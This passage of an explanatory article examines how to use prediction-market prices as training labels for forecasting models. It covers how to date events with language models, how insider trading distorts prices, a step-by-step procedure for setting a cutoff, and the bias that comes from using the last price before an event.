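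To save money, Nechepurenko first gave each question and its resolution date to a model without web search. He reports that this was enough for about two-thirds of the markets, because the question often contains the date. But the date in "by April 30" is a deadline, and the event may have happened weeks earlier. A model that can't search for the event may return the deadline, which dates the news too late. The whole dating process cost $1.20. Using the most expensive model with web search for every market would have cost about $240.

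To check the dates, he had a model from a different company date 50 of the events again. It returned a usable date for 45 of them, and 26 (58%) matched the original date exactly, far short of his 90% target. Ten pairs of dates were more than a week apart. Agreement was 79% for military and corporate events but only 36% for formal regulatory decisions, where one model may give the date of the announcement and the other the date the decision takes effect. Matching dates can also be wrong if both models made the same mistake.

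He could calculate scores for 88 markets, but only 12 of those scores stayed roughly the same when he shifted the event date by a few hours. The results again include prices that look like No share prices. For example, the price for Daniel Noboa to win Ecuador's 2025 presidential election falls from 0.60 to 0.014 just before the recorded event, and the market then resolves Yes. If these are No prices, traders were already 98.6% sure of his victory, which suggests that the recorded date is too late.

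### Traders who know before the public

Even when the news is dated accurately, a snapshot that predates all public evidence may partly reflect the outcome, because people who already know the answer can move the price by trading. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), this was the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

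Private information in a price isn't necessarily a defect in a training label. Suppose the public evidence supports a forecast of 20%. In a fifth of these cases, informed buying raises the price to 60%. In the rest, other traders notice that nobody is buying, and the price falls to 10%. The average label is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20, which is the right forecast for a model that reads only public news. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so the private information only adds noise. The labels have a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.16 if the outcomes were used as labels.

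The argument fails if other traders draw no conclusion from the missing purchases. If the price stays at 20% in those cases, the average label is 28%, eight points too high. The bias is likely to be upward because, as Nechepurenko notes, documented insiders more often knew that an event would happen than that it wouldn't. A developer could look for this bias by checking whether markets priced at 20% in each topic resolve Yes less than 20% of the time.

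Private information matters more when the market price is the benchmark than when it is an input. In the calibrated version of the example, the best possible forecast from public news has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while the market price has 0.12. A model can therefore lose to the market without having misread any evidence. Giving the model the price as an input causes no such problem if the price comes from the forecast date, because a model forecasting live on that date would also see a price that reflected any insider trading up to then.

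### A checking procedure

A researcher can check one question as follows:

1. Find out when the event happened. If it never happened, use the deadline, or an earlier date if the event became impossible before then.
2. Find the first public report that gave the answer away, including leaks and live coverage.
3. Keep the earlier of the two dates. A secret operation happens before the first report, but a minister may announce a resignation weeks before it takes effect.
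4. Subtract a margin for uncertainty about the time. If only the day is known, count back from the start of that day.
5. Take the last price before this cutoff, and check when the last trade took place.
6. Inspect any jumps in the price before the cutoff and look for earlier reports that could explain them.

The Iran market's recorded event date is 3 April at 00:00 UTC, so a one-day margin moves the cutoff to 2 April at 00:00. Nechepurenko doesn't list the price at that time, but his score for the last 24 hours before the event implies that Yes was at about 53%. By 00:00 on 3 April, it had risen to 67%. The researcher should therefore look for reports from 2 April and earlier, and move the cutoff earlier if any of them revealed the outcome.

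A price jump without a matching news report doesn't prove that the researcher missed one. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) points out that a large order moves the price because other traders can't rule out that the buyer knows something. If the buyer knows nothing, the price often returns to its old level. Other markets on the same event can also help explain a jump. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) uses 25 markets with different deadlines for a US strike on Iran to separate traders' views on whether a strike would happen from their views on when. If only the markets with near deadlines jump, the new information was probably about timing.

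The last price before the cutoff is a bad label for a whole dataset, even though it is the latest one free of public news. In the constant-chance example, the right forecast on opening day is 50%. The last price before the event averages 31% on questions that resolve Yes, and the price at the deadline is zero on those that resolve No. A model trained on these labels would learn to answer about 15% on opening day. Each price was correct when traders set it, but the labels are too low on average because the researcher has cut off every history that ended in Yes just before its price jumped to 100%.

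It's safer to fix the forecast date when the question opens, use the price from that date and reject the question only if the date falls after the cutoff. If the developer wants a later label, they should also fix its date in advance and use the outcome as the label for any question answered by then. When outcomes are the labels, the margin introduces a small bias, as leaving out the last hours before resolution does. With ten days left, a one-day margin lowers the share of Yes answers from 6.7% to 6.0%, so the margin should be only long enough to cover the uncertainty in the dates.
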